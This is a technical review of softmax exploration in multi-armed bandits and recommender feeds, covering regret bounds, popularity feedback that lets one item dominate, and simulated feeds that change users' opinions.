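$$P(\text{show item } i)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{N_i\,\hat\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

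Here $\hat\Delta_i$ is the gap between the current leader's average and item *i*'s. The rule is softmax with the gap squared and an α proportional to the item's own count. They prove that its regret reaches the best possible logarithmic rate in the long run, and recommend it as a direct replacement for softmax.

Two older methods also take account of uncertainty. Upper confidence bound rules give each item the highest like rate that its record makes plausible, and then always show the item with the highest figure. In the simplest version, UCB1, that figure is

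$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the item's average and $n_i$ its number of showings. The bonus shrinks as the system shows the item and creeps up while it does not, so no item stays hidden for ever. UCB1 involves no randomness. Its proven regret limit for the two videos is about 2,200 likes over a million showings.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and is now common in industry, uses random draws to choose which item to show. For each item, the system keeps a probability distribution over the item's possible like rates. It draws one rate from each distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. An item with few showings has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw even after a bad start.

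The following table applies these rules to the two unsuccessful videos, each competing against the proven one. (Thompson sampling starts here with all like rates equally plausible.)

| Rule | Chance of selection: no likes from 10 showings | Chance of selection: no likes from 10,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, α = 20 | 12% | 12% |
| Boltzmann-Gumbel | 40% | almost 0 |
| Maillard sampling | 45% | almost 0 |
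| Thompson sampling | 31% | almost 0 |
| UCB1 | 100% | 0 |

A cruder fix keeps softmax but periodically forces the system to show every item. In *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019) alternate short forced phases with softmax phases that double in length each time. In round *i*, the system shows every item $c\,i^{a}$ times, rounded down, before returning to softmax. They prove that regret grows as *K* ln<sup>1+*a*</sup> *T*, where *a* can be as small as one likes, so in theory this beats the ln² *T* of Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration.

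The proof gives little practical assurance, however. Its limit includes a constant that does not depend on *T*. For a gap of 0.05 and the settings that usually did best in Gupta and colleagues' experiments (*c* = 0.1, *a* = 0.7), this constant has more than seven million digits. With these settings, the number of forced showings also rounds down to zero in each of the first 26 rounds, which together contain about 134 million selections per item. They report that the method matched or beat its rivals on several real datasets, but if their code rounded as the formula does, those experiments probably tested ordinary softmax with a rising α.

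### How well a fixed α does in simulations

Plain softmax often does well in practice. Kuleshov and Precup compared it with five other methods, including epsilon-greedy selection, UCB1 and UCB1-Tuned, which also estimates how noisy each item's rewards are. They did not test Thompson sampling. Their problems had 2, 5, 10 or 50 items, with true average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and three levels of noise. Each run lasted 1,000 turns, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

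Softmax with a fixed α had the lowest regret on nine of the twelve problems. On the other three, which had the most noise and ten items or fewer, it came second to UCB1-Tuned. Epsilon-greedy was usually close behind softmax. The upper confidence bound rules got much worse as the number of items grew.

They chose the best settings for every method on every problem, which a platform can't do in advance. With ten items, the best α depended strongly on the noise:

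| α | Regret, noise 0.01 | Regret, noise 0.1 | Regret, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 112.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 101.9 |
| 20 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 |
| 10 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 95.4 |

Noise is the standard deviation of a single reward. An α of 20 was the best of these values at the highest noise level, but at the lowest its regret was almost five times that of the best setting.

Feeds probably resemble the noisiest problems. A single response to a video with a 10% like rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, six times a gap of 0.05 between two videos' like rates. In the noisiest ten-item problem, the noise is about eleven times the typical gap between the best two items. In the problem with the middle noise level, the noise and the gap are about equal. So the problems on which softmax won most clearly are not much like a feed.

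Two other features of the design help softmax. Every item started with an average of 1, the highest possible true value, so the system tried untested items early. This provided some of the deliberate exploration that softmax lacks. The runs were also short, at 1,000 turns. If a rule has a small chance of settling on the wrong item for good, most of the lost reward would come after the run ends.

### When the softmax mix is itself the goal

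So far, every showing of an inferior item has counted as a loss. A platform might instead want the mix that softmax produces, because users get bored if they see the same thing every time. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) redefines regret for this case as how far the system's choices are from the probabilities that softmax would give if the system knew the true averages.

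They prove that the system needs hardly any deliberate exploration for this problem. It can show every item once and then apply softmax, with a fixed α, to the averages it has. Under one standard measure of distance, its total regret then grows more slowly than any power of *T*, which is close to the best possible.

This works because the target gives every item a share of the exposure, so further showings can correct a wrong estimate. At α = 20, the video with no likes from ten showings has at least about a 12% chance of being chosen over the proven one on every turn, so it should collect another 100 showings within about 840 turns. The trap in the earlier example came from raising α, which this system never does.

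Self-correction becomes very slow at high α. At α = 100, the same video has about one chance in 22,000 of being shown. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh show that as α grows without limit, their measure of regret becomes the ordinary one, and the need for exploration returns. Their result is also consistent with the earlier theorems. With α fixed at 20, the system still loses 13,400 likes per million showings on the two videos, but on this view it gives them up in exchange for variety.

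### Why very many items change the answer

The theorems against softmax use two items, whereas a platform may have millions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) shows that once the number of items exceeds about √*T*, where *T* is the number of showings, testing every item loses more reward than the system can gain by finding the best one. For a million showings, that threshold is about 1,000 items. Standard upper confidence bound rules then explore far too much. In the paper's simulations, greedy selection after one showing of each item did better than these rules, and greedy selection on a random subset of items did best.

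Greedy selection works here because there are many good items. If the leading item starts to do poorly, its average drops below that of another item, and the system switches to that item. The switch loses little because the new item is probably also good. Bayati and colleagues call this free exploration.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, extend the argument to softmax with a rising α. They were trying to explain why some methods for training language models work without tracking uncertainty, but the theorem is about bandits in general. Suppose that at least *r* items always keep averages above some high level. Each of them adds a large term to the softmax denominator. An item whose average is δ below that level then has a chance of selection of at most

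$$\frac{1}{r}\,e^{-\alpha\delta}$$

When softmax doesn't pick the leading item, it usually picks another good one. If the inverse temperature α rises at the right rate, the total regret with *m* items grows roughly as *m* + *T*/*m*, the same as for greedy selection. The first term is the regret from trying every item once.

The benefit of accounting for uncertainty varied across their simulations. It was large with 20 items and 50,000 turns, where regret was 1,056 for greedy selection, 604 for softmax and 102 for Thompson sampling. With 100 items, the three methods had about the same regret. With 400 items and 5,000 turns, softmax had slightly lower regret than Thompson sampling, at 398 against 444.

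A large platform easily has enough items, since √*T* is only a million even with a trillion showings. The assumption that many items are close to the best is harder to meet. The theorem assumes that a fair number succeed nearly 100% of the time, and the main simulations spread true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%, but engagement rates on most real platforms are below 1%.

Rescaling solves only part of this problem. If the best available like rate is about 15%, one could define a good video as one with a rate close to that, and Bayati and colleagues say their results extend to other ranges. But the proof for likes relies on good items that never look bad, even after a single showing. An item with a success rate near 100% has at least a 20% chance of meeting that condition. A video with a 15% like rate has at most a 15% chance, because the first viewer has to like it, and one with a 1%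 like rate has at most a 1% chance. A feed would need many more good items to make up the difference. Bayati and colleagues also have a theorem for rewards in general, but its guarantee is weaker because, with *k* items, the second part of the regret grows as *T*/√*k* instead of *T*/*k*.

How rare near-perfect items are also matters. When Overman and Bayati made them progressively rarer, greedy selection's regret rose from 43 to 389 with 50 items and from 266 to 613 with 400 items. In a feed, this rarity will vary from user to user. Someone who likes football has thousands of good videos to choose from, while someone who restores antique clocks may have a dozen.

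A platform can't show every video to every user even once, so it starts from predicted scores. Overman and Bayati also tested this case, using 2,000 items and 50,000 turns and giving each item a starting score equal to its true rate plus a large random error. Softmax that started from these scores had a regret of 174, against 1,166 for Thompson sampling with the same information. With only 20 items, softmax did worse, with a regret of 588 against 123. So rough predictions can replace a lot of exploration if there are enough good items for some of them to start near the top. Giving everything new a cautiously low score, like the 0.05 that kept the better video hidden in the opening example, has the opposite effect.

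In these results, a system can have low regret without having found the best item or treating equally good items equally. If a thousand videos are equally good, a nearly greedy system can settle on one of them after a few lucky early responses. It loses almost no likes by doing so, but the other 999 get very little exposure.

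## How popularity feedback lets one item dominate

When a recommender scores items by popularity, early likes raise an item's score, the higher score gets it shown more often, and the extra showings bring more likes. An early lead therefore reinforces itself, even if it came from luck. In a bandit problem, early luck can also mislead the system, but further showings bring an item's average closer to its true like rate.

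### A model with equally good items

A hypothetical feed shows how strongly popularity feedback can favor one item even when all items are equally good. The feed has *k* such items and identical users, so each item's share of likes matches its share of exposure. An item's score is the popularity weight, ω, multiplied by its share of recent likes, so it ranges from 0 for an item with no recent likes to ω for an item with all of them.

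The feed picks items by softmax. The shares are steady if the exposure they produce brings in likes in the same proportions:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{Kp_j}}{\sum_l e^{Kp_l}},\qquad K=\alpha\omega$$

Here $p_j$ is item *j*'s share of recent likes. The inverse temperature and the popularity weight matter only through their product, *K*, which measures the strength of the feedback.

Equal shares always satisfy this equation, because equal scores give every item 1/*k* of the exposure, but they may not last. Suppose one item's share of likes rises by a small amount ε. Its weight in the softmax formula is multiplied by about 1 + *K*ε. Because it started with 1/*k* of the exposure, its share of the next likes is higher by about *K*ε/*k*. The lead shrinks if *K* is below *k* and grows if *K* is above *k*. With 21 items and a popularity weight of 0.5, equal shares would therefore recover from any small disturbance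 as long as α stayed below 42.

### How a hit sustains itself

A large lead can survive at a much lower *K*. Suppose one item has a share *p*, and the other *k* − 1 items split the rest equally. The odds between the leader and any one rival must match the odds that softmax gives for the gap in their scores:

$$\frac{p(k-1)}{1-p}=\exp\!\left(K\,\frac{kp-1}{k-1}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives the *K* at which the leader's share is steady:

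$$K=\frac{k-1}{kp-1}\,\ln\frac{p(k-1)}{1-p}$$

With 21 items, the values are:

| Leader's share | *K* at which it is steady |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5 |
| 20% | 10.1 |
| 40% | 7.0 |
| 60% | 5.9 |
| 78% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 5.8 |
| 98% | 7.0 |

An item can stay ahead only if *K* is at least about 5.54, and at that value the leader has 78% of the likes. For any larger *K*, a leader has two possible steady shares, but only the larger one is stable. The smaller one is a tipping point. At *K* = 7, the two shares are 40% and 98%. A leader with 45% of recent likes gets 49% of the next exposure and keeps growing until it reaches 98%, while one with 35% gets 32% and falls back.

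An α of 14 and a popularity weight of 0.5 give this *K* of 7. In the earlier table on catalogue size, an item that led 20 rivals by half a point also got 98% of the exposure at α = 14. The lead was an assumption in that example, but here it comes entirely from the item's popularity.

When *K* is between 5.54 and 21, equal shares and a single dominant item are both stable, and chance and early history determine which one the feed reaches. The starting like count can also matter. At *K* = 7, if every item starts with zero likes, the first item to get a like has 100% of the likes and a 98% chance of being shown next. If the feed instead credits every item with one like at the start, the first real like raises that item's share to only 9% and its chance of being shown next to 6%, and its lead tends to fade.

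Luck can also push an item past the tipping point later, especially if the feed counts only a short run of recent likes. At *K* = 14 the tipping point is about 11%, compared with an equal share of 4.8%. If the feed counts the last 100 likes, an item's share varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The tipping point is then less than three standard deviations away, and one of the 21 items will probably reach it before long. If the feed counts the last 10,000 likes, the tipping point is about 28 standard deviations away.

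Lowering α slightly may not end an existing hit. If a platform reduced *K* from 10 to 6, the hit would keep 93% of the likes, even though a feed that started with equal shares at *K* = 6 would probably never produce one. To end the hit, the platform would have to lower *K* below 5.54.

Two items can't share the lead for long. With 21 items, two equal leaders can stay balanced only if *K* is at least about 9.3, and even then any small gap between them more than triples at each step.

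The size of the catalogue affects the two thresholds very differently:

| Items | Smallest *K* that can sustain a hit | Hit's share at that *K* | *K* above which equal shares are unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 58% | 3 |
| 21 | 5.5 | 78% | 21 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 84% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 89% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.6 | 94% | 1,000,000 |

The first threshold grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of items, and the second grows in proportion to the number itself. In a large catalogue, a tiny lead is therefore very unlikely to grow into a hit, but an existing hit can survive quite easily. A campaign, a celebrity's post or a burst of luck while likes are still few could give an item the large lead it needs to become a hit.

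A hit can last even when a rival is better. Suppose α = 14, ω = 0.5, and the rival scores 0.1 higher for quality. The hit's popularity still adds about 0.49 to its score, so the odds remain roughly 230 to 1 in its favour. Personal taste would weaken this effect, because users would differ on the rest of the score. The thresholds are therefore only a rough guide for a feed with personal scores, like the one Davidson and Ye simulated.

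The thresholds also depend on how popularity enters the score. Under the power law described earlier, where the score is the logarithm of an item's likes, the threshold is α = 1 for any number of items. Leads shrink towards equal shares when α is below 1, while even a tiny lead tends to grow until one item has everything when α is above 1. There is therefore no range of α in which both equal shares and dominance by one item are stable.

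### The same equation in physics and economics

Physicists know this equation from the mean-field Potts model, in which each of *n* particles takes one of *q* colours and tends to match all the others. *Glauber Dynamics for the mean-field Potts Model* (Cuff, Ding and colleagues, 2012) studies a version where one randomly chosen particle at a time picks a new colour, with softmax odds based on the colours' current shares. If the particles are likes and the colours are items, this is a feed that counts *n* likes, with each new like replacing a random old one. The paper's equation for the first threshold matches the equation for a dominant item, with *K* equal to twice the paper's inverse temperature β.

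They prove how long such a system takes to lose all trace of its starting point. Below the first threshold, the time is about

$$\frac{n\ln n}{2(1-K/k)}$$

steps. For 1,000 likes, 21 items and *K* = 3, that is about 4,000 new likes. Above the threshold, the time from the worst starting points grows exponentially with *n*. A feed that averages over more likes is therefore less likely to produce an accidental hit, but also takes far longer to get rid of one.

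A third value of *K*, about 6.3 for 21 items, lies between the two thresholds. Over unlimited time, the system would spend nearly all its time close to equal shares if *K* is below this value, and with one dominant item if *K* is above it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model*, analyse the range where one colour dominates. Every colour is equally likely to dominate, so the system eventually passes from one to another, but each change takes a very long time. In a feed, posts will probably go out of date before such a change happens.

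Economists reached similar mathematics by assuming that people like to conform. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) start with a standard logistic model of choice, which is softmax with two options, and add a desire to match other people's choices. They find that several stable patterns of behaviour can exist once the social influence passes a threshold. *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* extends the approach to any finite number of options. In the imaginary feed, the algorithm creates the same dependence on other people's choices by selecting what users see, although the users have no wish to conform and may not know what is popular. On a platform that also displays like counts, both effects could operate at once.

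### Eight copies of one music market

Each song or video on a real platform has only one history, so it's hard to tell whether a hit won because it was better or because it got an early lead. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this by running several histories in parallel. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

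The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. People in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, or "worlds", also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so any lasting difference between worlds had to come from chance and people's responses to it.

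In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person, with download counts beside them. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Each world had about 700 people and the independent group about 1,400, according to the *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006). At least half of the participants downloaded nothing. In the second experiment, each world recorded about 1,000 downloads, or about 21 per song.

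With so few downloads, the worlds would have differed somewhat even if nobody had paid attention to the counts. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice as large as each world, randomly split it in half 1,000 times, and measured how much the halves differed.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which also listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs also varied most in their share of downloads, from modest successes to runaway hits.

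*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, began by showing songs with their true popularity inverted. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not stay inverted. This is roughly what we would expect if popularity feedback can change many outcomes but is too weak to cancel large differences in quality.

Music Lab is good evidence that popularity feedback makes success more unequal and harder to predict, but weaker evidence that one item can take nearly the whole market. The Gini coefficients levelled off as more people took part, which suggests that no song was taking over. The experiment also had no recommender that drew songs at random and no α to vary. In the second experiment, people saw the counts and the popularity order together, so we can't separate the effect of the counts from the effect of the order, which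 is mainly what feeds control.

### Why a scarce kind of item can rise

Popularity ranking can also favour whole classes of items. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens argue in *The Few-get-richer* (2019) that a class can attract more clicks in total when it has fewer items. Suppose a news site ranks 20 articles by clicks, and only three lean left. Readers who want left-leaning news concentrate their clicks on those three, while the other readers spread theirs over the remaining 17. The three articles rise to the top, where they also get clicks from people who have no preference and click on something near the top.

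In their model, a user's interest in a class is divided equally among its items, and each step up the ranking multiplies an item's odds of a click by the same factor, which the researchers call β. The rule amounts to softmax over positions in the ranking, with the logarithm of β, not β itself, as the inverse temperature. The researchers vary β in simulations and find that a larger β gives the smaller class an even bigger share. But β describes how users click. The recommender always ranks the most clicked item first, so it has no α to vary here either.

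They tested the idea on 786 people, who each chose one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs from a vertical list. The dog pictures started at the bottom. In half of the groups the order stayed fixed, and in the other half the site kept re-sorting the pictures by clicks. The dog pictures' share of all clicks was:

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Fixed order | Sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
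| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

Three dog pictures got more clicks than 17 did when pictures were sorted by popularity, but fewer when the order was fixed. The peak may have come at eight dog pictures rather than three because that group happened to include more self-described dog people. When Germano and colleagues simulated groups with the same mix of people, using click behaviour estimated from the experiment, the share rose steadily from 47% with 17 dog pictures to 75% with three.

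This result has two limitations. Each popularity-sorted group had only about 100 people and ran once, whereas Music Lab used eight parallel worlds to show how much luck could change the outcome. The model also assumes that people in effect choose a class first and an item second. Without any ranking, someone with no preference would click on the three dog pictures as often in total as on the 17 cat pictures, so each dog picture would get nearly six times as many clicks as each cat picture. This assumption seems plausible for cats and dogs, or for left-leaning and right-leaning news, but less so for a feed of short videos, where people may not think in terms of classes at all.

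If the effect carries over to feeds, it complicates exploration. Platforms sometimes insert extra items from a rare class to learn whether users like them. Germano and colleagues point out that this could reduce the total number of clicks on the class by spreading its fans' clicks across more items. By the same logic, removing some sources of false news might send more traffic to those that remain.

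### Simulated feeds ranked by popularity

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, isolate the effect of the ranking rule. They simulate a social network in which 1,000 users post, comment and react over 30 days. Each feed shows 12 posts at a time, all less than 36 hours old. Users have no tastes and pick posts from their feed at random, so nothing about a post itself can make it a hit.

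They compared several ways of choosing the 12 posts, including ranking by popularity and collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories have liked:

| Rule | Gini coefficient for posts | Posts shown at least once | Creators shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 38.5% | 99.6% |
| Most popular first | 0.99 | 1.8% | 29.2% |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.20 | 99.4% | 100% |
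| Followed accounts, newest first | 0.57 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Followed accounts, most popular first | 0.84 | 74.3% | almost 100% |

(The two feeds based on followed accounts take up to 60% of their posts from those accounts and the rest from the whole network.)

Under popularity ranking, random early reactions led to lasting success. Two hours after posting, the rank correlation between a post's popularity so far and its later exposure was already 0.98, while under collaborative filtering it stayed below 0.03.

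The Gini coefficient of 0.99 does not mean that one post dominated. The coefficient would have been 0.98 even if 1.8% of the posts had shared all the exposure equally. Each feed had 12 places, so no post could take more than a twelfth of the exposure.

Under popularity ranking, more creators appeared in the feed when posts expired sooner or the feed was larger. When posts expired after 24 hours, 39% of creators appeared at least once, compared with 25% when posts lasted 48 hours, because expiry removes the most popular posts and gives new ones a chance to replace them. For the same reason, running the simulation for 90 days instead of 30 raised the figure from 29% to 67%. Feed size mattered even more, with 15% of creators appearing when the feed had six places and 56% when it had 24. But a larger feed did little to weaken the link between early popularity and later exposure, because the extra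 places went to the next most popular posts.

Limiting part of the feed to followed accounts replaced one global contest with many local ones, which kept more posts in circulation. It also favoured creators with many connections, whose posts could compete in more feeds. In larger networks, most of the benefit to circulation disappeared. Morini and colleagues kept network density constant, so a user in a network of 10,000 had about ten times as many connections as in the original network. With so many posts competing in each feed, local popularity became almost as self-reinforcing as global popularity.

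All of these rankings are greedy, so the study can't show how much a lower α would help. The excellent result for collaborative filtering also depends on the reactions being random, because without shared tastes the algorithm has no lasting popularity pattern to learn and amplify. The researchers note that collaborative filtering does amplify popularity in studies using real, uneven data.

### More variety for each person, less overall

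Two simulations that start from real purchases and listening records show how popularity feedback can let one item dominate, and how variety can rise for each person while falling across everyone. Suppose ten shoppers each buy only their own favourite product, so every product has 10% of sales. A recommender then leads all of them to spend half their money on the same bestseller. Each shopper now buys two products instead of one, but the bestseller has half of all sales.

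In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) trained seven recommenders on Amazon purchase histories and simulated two more years of shopping, with monthly retraining. For each purchase, a simulated shopper either took one of 20 recommendations or chose independently. They varied the adoption rate, meaning the chance of taking a recommendation, from 0 to 100%.

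As adoption rose, individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly, but with most recommenders the purchases of all shoppers together became more concentrated. LightGCN, which learns from the network of shoppers and products, recommended only the 20 most popular items and reduced collective diversity by up to 28%. But accurate recommenders don't always concentrate purchases. NeuMF, a neural network that made the most accurate predictions in the study, raised individual diversity the most, and at full adoption its collective diversity was about the same as with no recommendations.

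*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, adds music listening data from Last.fm and tests a partly different set of recommenders. On the Amazon data, the collective Gini coefficient under one recommender, SpectralCF, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Collective diversity changed much less on the music data, so the same algorithm can concentrate demand far more in one market than in another.

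The follow-up also found that individual diversity fell month by month at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Some of the narrowing must then come from the way simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of the items they consider are ones they have already chosen often. So Barlacchi and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the gain from recommendations is illusory because the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

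Their measure of individual diversity is also narrower than it sounds. It is the Gini coefficient of a person's purchases across only the items they have bought, so someone who buys two things equally often gets the same score as someone who buys 50 things equally often. In the example of the ten shoppers, the measure would show no change.

Both studies include a softmax rule, but only for the choices users make on their own. In the follow-up, each user has a fixed temperature, estimated from how quickly that person tried new items in the real data. The recommenders always list their 20 highest-scoring items, and users who follow a recommendation pick from the list with probability proportional to the items' scores rather than to their exponentials. The main thing that varies is therefore the adoption rate, which sets how often users follow the recommender, rather than a parameter like α,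 which controls how the recommender chooses.

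## A simulated feed where one video went viral at a middle setting

Music Lab and the simulations based on shopping and listening data show what popularity feedback can do, but none of them varied how strongly a softmax recommender favours high scores. Davidson and Ye varied this strength, α, by running their simulated feed at ten values from 2 to 20. At α = 14, one item sometimes took over the whole feed. This seemed much less likely at lower and higher values.

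Davidson and Ye built on a model by Rossi and colleagues, described in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018). In that model, personalised recommendations favoured more extreme opinions, and extra randomness could weaken this effect while making the recommender somewhat less effective. Davidson and Ye added a larger choice of items, a large group of users, and a score that depends partly on an item's popularity among all users.

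### How the users behave

The feed has 500 users, each with an opinion on a single topic, from −1 to 1. Each item has a fixed stance on the same scale. The main version has 21 items, with stances at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1. At each of 1,000 steps, the feed shows every user one item, which the user can like, dislike or ignore.

The choice depends on the gap *d* between the user's opinion and the item's stance. Each response has a payoff:

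$$\text{like: }\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(1.5d)\qquad\text{dislike: }\tfrac12-\tfrac12\cos(1.5d)\qquad\text{ignore: }\tfrac12-\tfrac12\cos(3d)$$

Users pick a response by a softmax rule of their own, with an inverse temperature of 9 that has nothing to do with the feed's α. The formulas give these chances:

| Gap | Like | Ignore | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
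| 0.7 | 49% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 13% | 86% |

These users are easy to please. Someone with an opinion of 0 will usually like any of the 13 items between −0.6 and 0.6.

How much of an item they watch follows a different rule. For a user with opinion *x* and an item with stance *c*, the share watched is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5xc}}$$

Users watch more of an item when it is on their side of the debate, and more still when it is extreme. A user with an opinion of 0.2 watches 55% of an item that matches their opinion exactly but 73% of an item at 1, even though they would like that item only about 16% of the time. Everyone watches exactly half of an item at 0.

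Watching then changes the user's opinion:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,[\,w\,c+(1-w)\,x\,]+(1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{start}}$$

The new opinion is an average of the item's stance, the user's current opinion and the opinion the user started with. λ sets how easily users are swayed, and in the main runs it is very high, at 0.9. If a user who started at 0.2 sees a single item at 0.6, their opinion moves to 0.43, whether or not they liked the item.

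### How the feed scores items

The score of item *j* for a given user has three parts:

$$s_j=\frac{(1-\omega)(A_j+B_j)}{2}+\omega\,C_j$$

*A* is the share of past showings of the item that this user liked. *B* rises with the average fraction of the item that the user watched, from 0.08 at zero to 0.5 at a quarter, 0.92 at half, and close to 1 above that. *C* is the item's share of all users' likes during the last δ steps. The popularity weight, ω, sets how much *C* counts. In the main sweep, ω is 0.5 and δ is 5.

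For an item the user has never seen, *A* is zero and *B* is presumably 0.08, so with ω at 0.5 the personal part of the score is only 0.02. A single like usually lifts it to nearly 0.5, which has a large effect on everything that follows.

The printed formula for *A* counts likes up to and including the current step but showings only before it, so the share could exceed 1. According to the paper, *A* never exceeds 1, so the two counts presumably cover the same steps in the simulation. The paper uses α and β for the shape parameters of the distribution that supplied the starting opinions, but it also uses β for the users' own inverse temperature.

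### Raising α from 2 to 20

Davidson and Ye ran the feed 50 times at each even value of α. Likes and watch time rose with α because the feed showed users more of what they had already liked. By around α = 7, the feed received more than 80% of all possible likes, and on average users watched more than 60% of what they saw.

The paper shows two runs in detail, both with opinions that start clustered around 0. At α = 14, recommendations stayed widely spread for most of the run. At about step 800, the item at 0.1 went viral, and the feed recommended it to everyone from then on. It finished with over 100,000 more likes than any other item. That is about as many as 500 users can give in 200 steps, so the item must have received almost every like after it went viral. *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users’ Opinion Dynamics*, a short conference abstract by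 Davidson and Ye, appears to present the same run.

At α = 18, no item dominated. Each user kept getting the same few items, these differed between users, and likes were spread much more evenly over the catalogue. More users also ended up near the extremes.

### What happened to opinions

Davidson and Ye started the feed with two kinds of population. In the neutral one, opinions form a single hump around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.38, and in the polarised one they form two humps with a standard deviation of 0.52. They measured polarisation as twice the average distance from the mean opinion, and radicalisation as the average squared opinion, which gives extra weight to people near −1 or 1.

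The neutral population became more polarised and more radicalised at every α, and the increases generally grew with α. At the highest settings, polarisation rose by about 34% and radicalisation by 69%. For the example run at α = 18, the paper reports increases of 88% and 40% and labels both as polarisation. The 88% is almost certainly radicalisation, since squaring the opinions makes any spread look larger. In the polarised population, polarisation and radicalisation both fell at every α.

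The same feed spread opinions out in the neutral population and narrowed them in the polarised one, mostly because the two started from different points. The neutral population's average squared opinion rose by 69%, from 0.14 to about 0.24, while the polarised population's fell from 0.27. Both seem to have been moving towards a similar spread, which depended more on the range of items and the rules of the feed than on where people started. The two populations' watch rates also became almost equal at α = 16 to 18, which supports this.

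Both measures generally rose, except in the neutral population at α = 14, where they dipped and their confidence intervals became much wider. Davidson and Ye attribute the dip to runs in which one item went viral. This makes sense, because a hit near 0 pulls everyone towards the middle. If the feed shows a user only the item at 0, the user's opinion settles at 18% of its starting value (from 0.5 to 0.09, for example), which reduces radicalisation by 97%.

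When all the simulations were repeated with users who are much harder to sway (λ = 0.2), polarisation and radicalisation fell in both populations at every α. This suggests that the earlier increases in the neutral population depended on the assumption that a few videos can change someone's mind. The dip at α = 14 remained and was more pronounced.

### Why a hit needs a middle setting

Davidson and Ye describe α = 14 as a balance between exploration and exploitation. They argue that a feed with a low α is too random for one item to go viral, while a feed with a high α keeps showing users what they have already liked. Both effects can be quantified.

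At low α, popularity is too weak to keep one item dominant. In the earlier model of identical users, one of 21 items can stay dominant only if *K*, the product of α and ω, is at least about 5.5. With ω at 0.5, that requires an α of at least 11. At α = 14, *K* is 7, and the model predicts that a hit would hold 98% of the likes, which is close to the example run, where the hit reached everyone.

That model can't explain why hits become rare again at high α, because at α = 18, *K* is 9, which is more than enough to keep a hit going. Hits become rare because users see new videos less often.

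Suppose a user has one favourite, which they always like and watch almost to the end, and has never seen the other 20 items. Ignoring popularity, the favourite scores 0.50 and each of the others 0.02. At α = 14, the favourite is about 840 times as likely to be recommended as any one of the others, so the user sees something else about once in 43 recommendations. At α = 18, it is about 5,700 times as likely, and the user sees something else about once in 290 recommendations.

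This favourite is largely a matter of chance. Users have no history at the start, so their first recommendation is random, and they may well like it because they like almost anything within 0.5 of their own opinion. If they do, at α = 14 the feed will show them the same item next time with a probability of about 98%. Different users get different first items, so they settle on different favourites. Their opinions then move towards those favourites, which is probably why a high α spread out the neutral population.

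The table puts the two effects side by side, with tipping points from the model of identical users.

| α | *K* | Tipping point | Average wait for a locked-in user to see something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | none, as no hit can last | 7 steps |
| 12 | 6 | 56% | 17 steps |
| 14 | 7 | 40% | 43 steps |
| 16 | 8 | 31% | 110 steps |
| 18 | 9 | 25% | 290 steps |
| 20 | 10 | 20% | 750 steps |

As α rises, an item needs a smaller lead before its popularity will make it go viral. But building that lead takes longer, because users rarely see anything outside their own favourites.

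Popularity shortens the wait somewhat. If a rising item already has 20% of recent likes, a locked-in user who has never seen it will wait about 280 steps on average to see it at α = 14, and about 1,370 steps at α = 18, which is longer than the entire simulation. Once the user has seen and liked the item, its personal score is about as good as the old favourite's, and its popularity puts it ahead.

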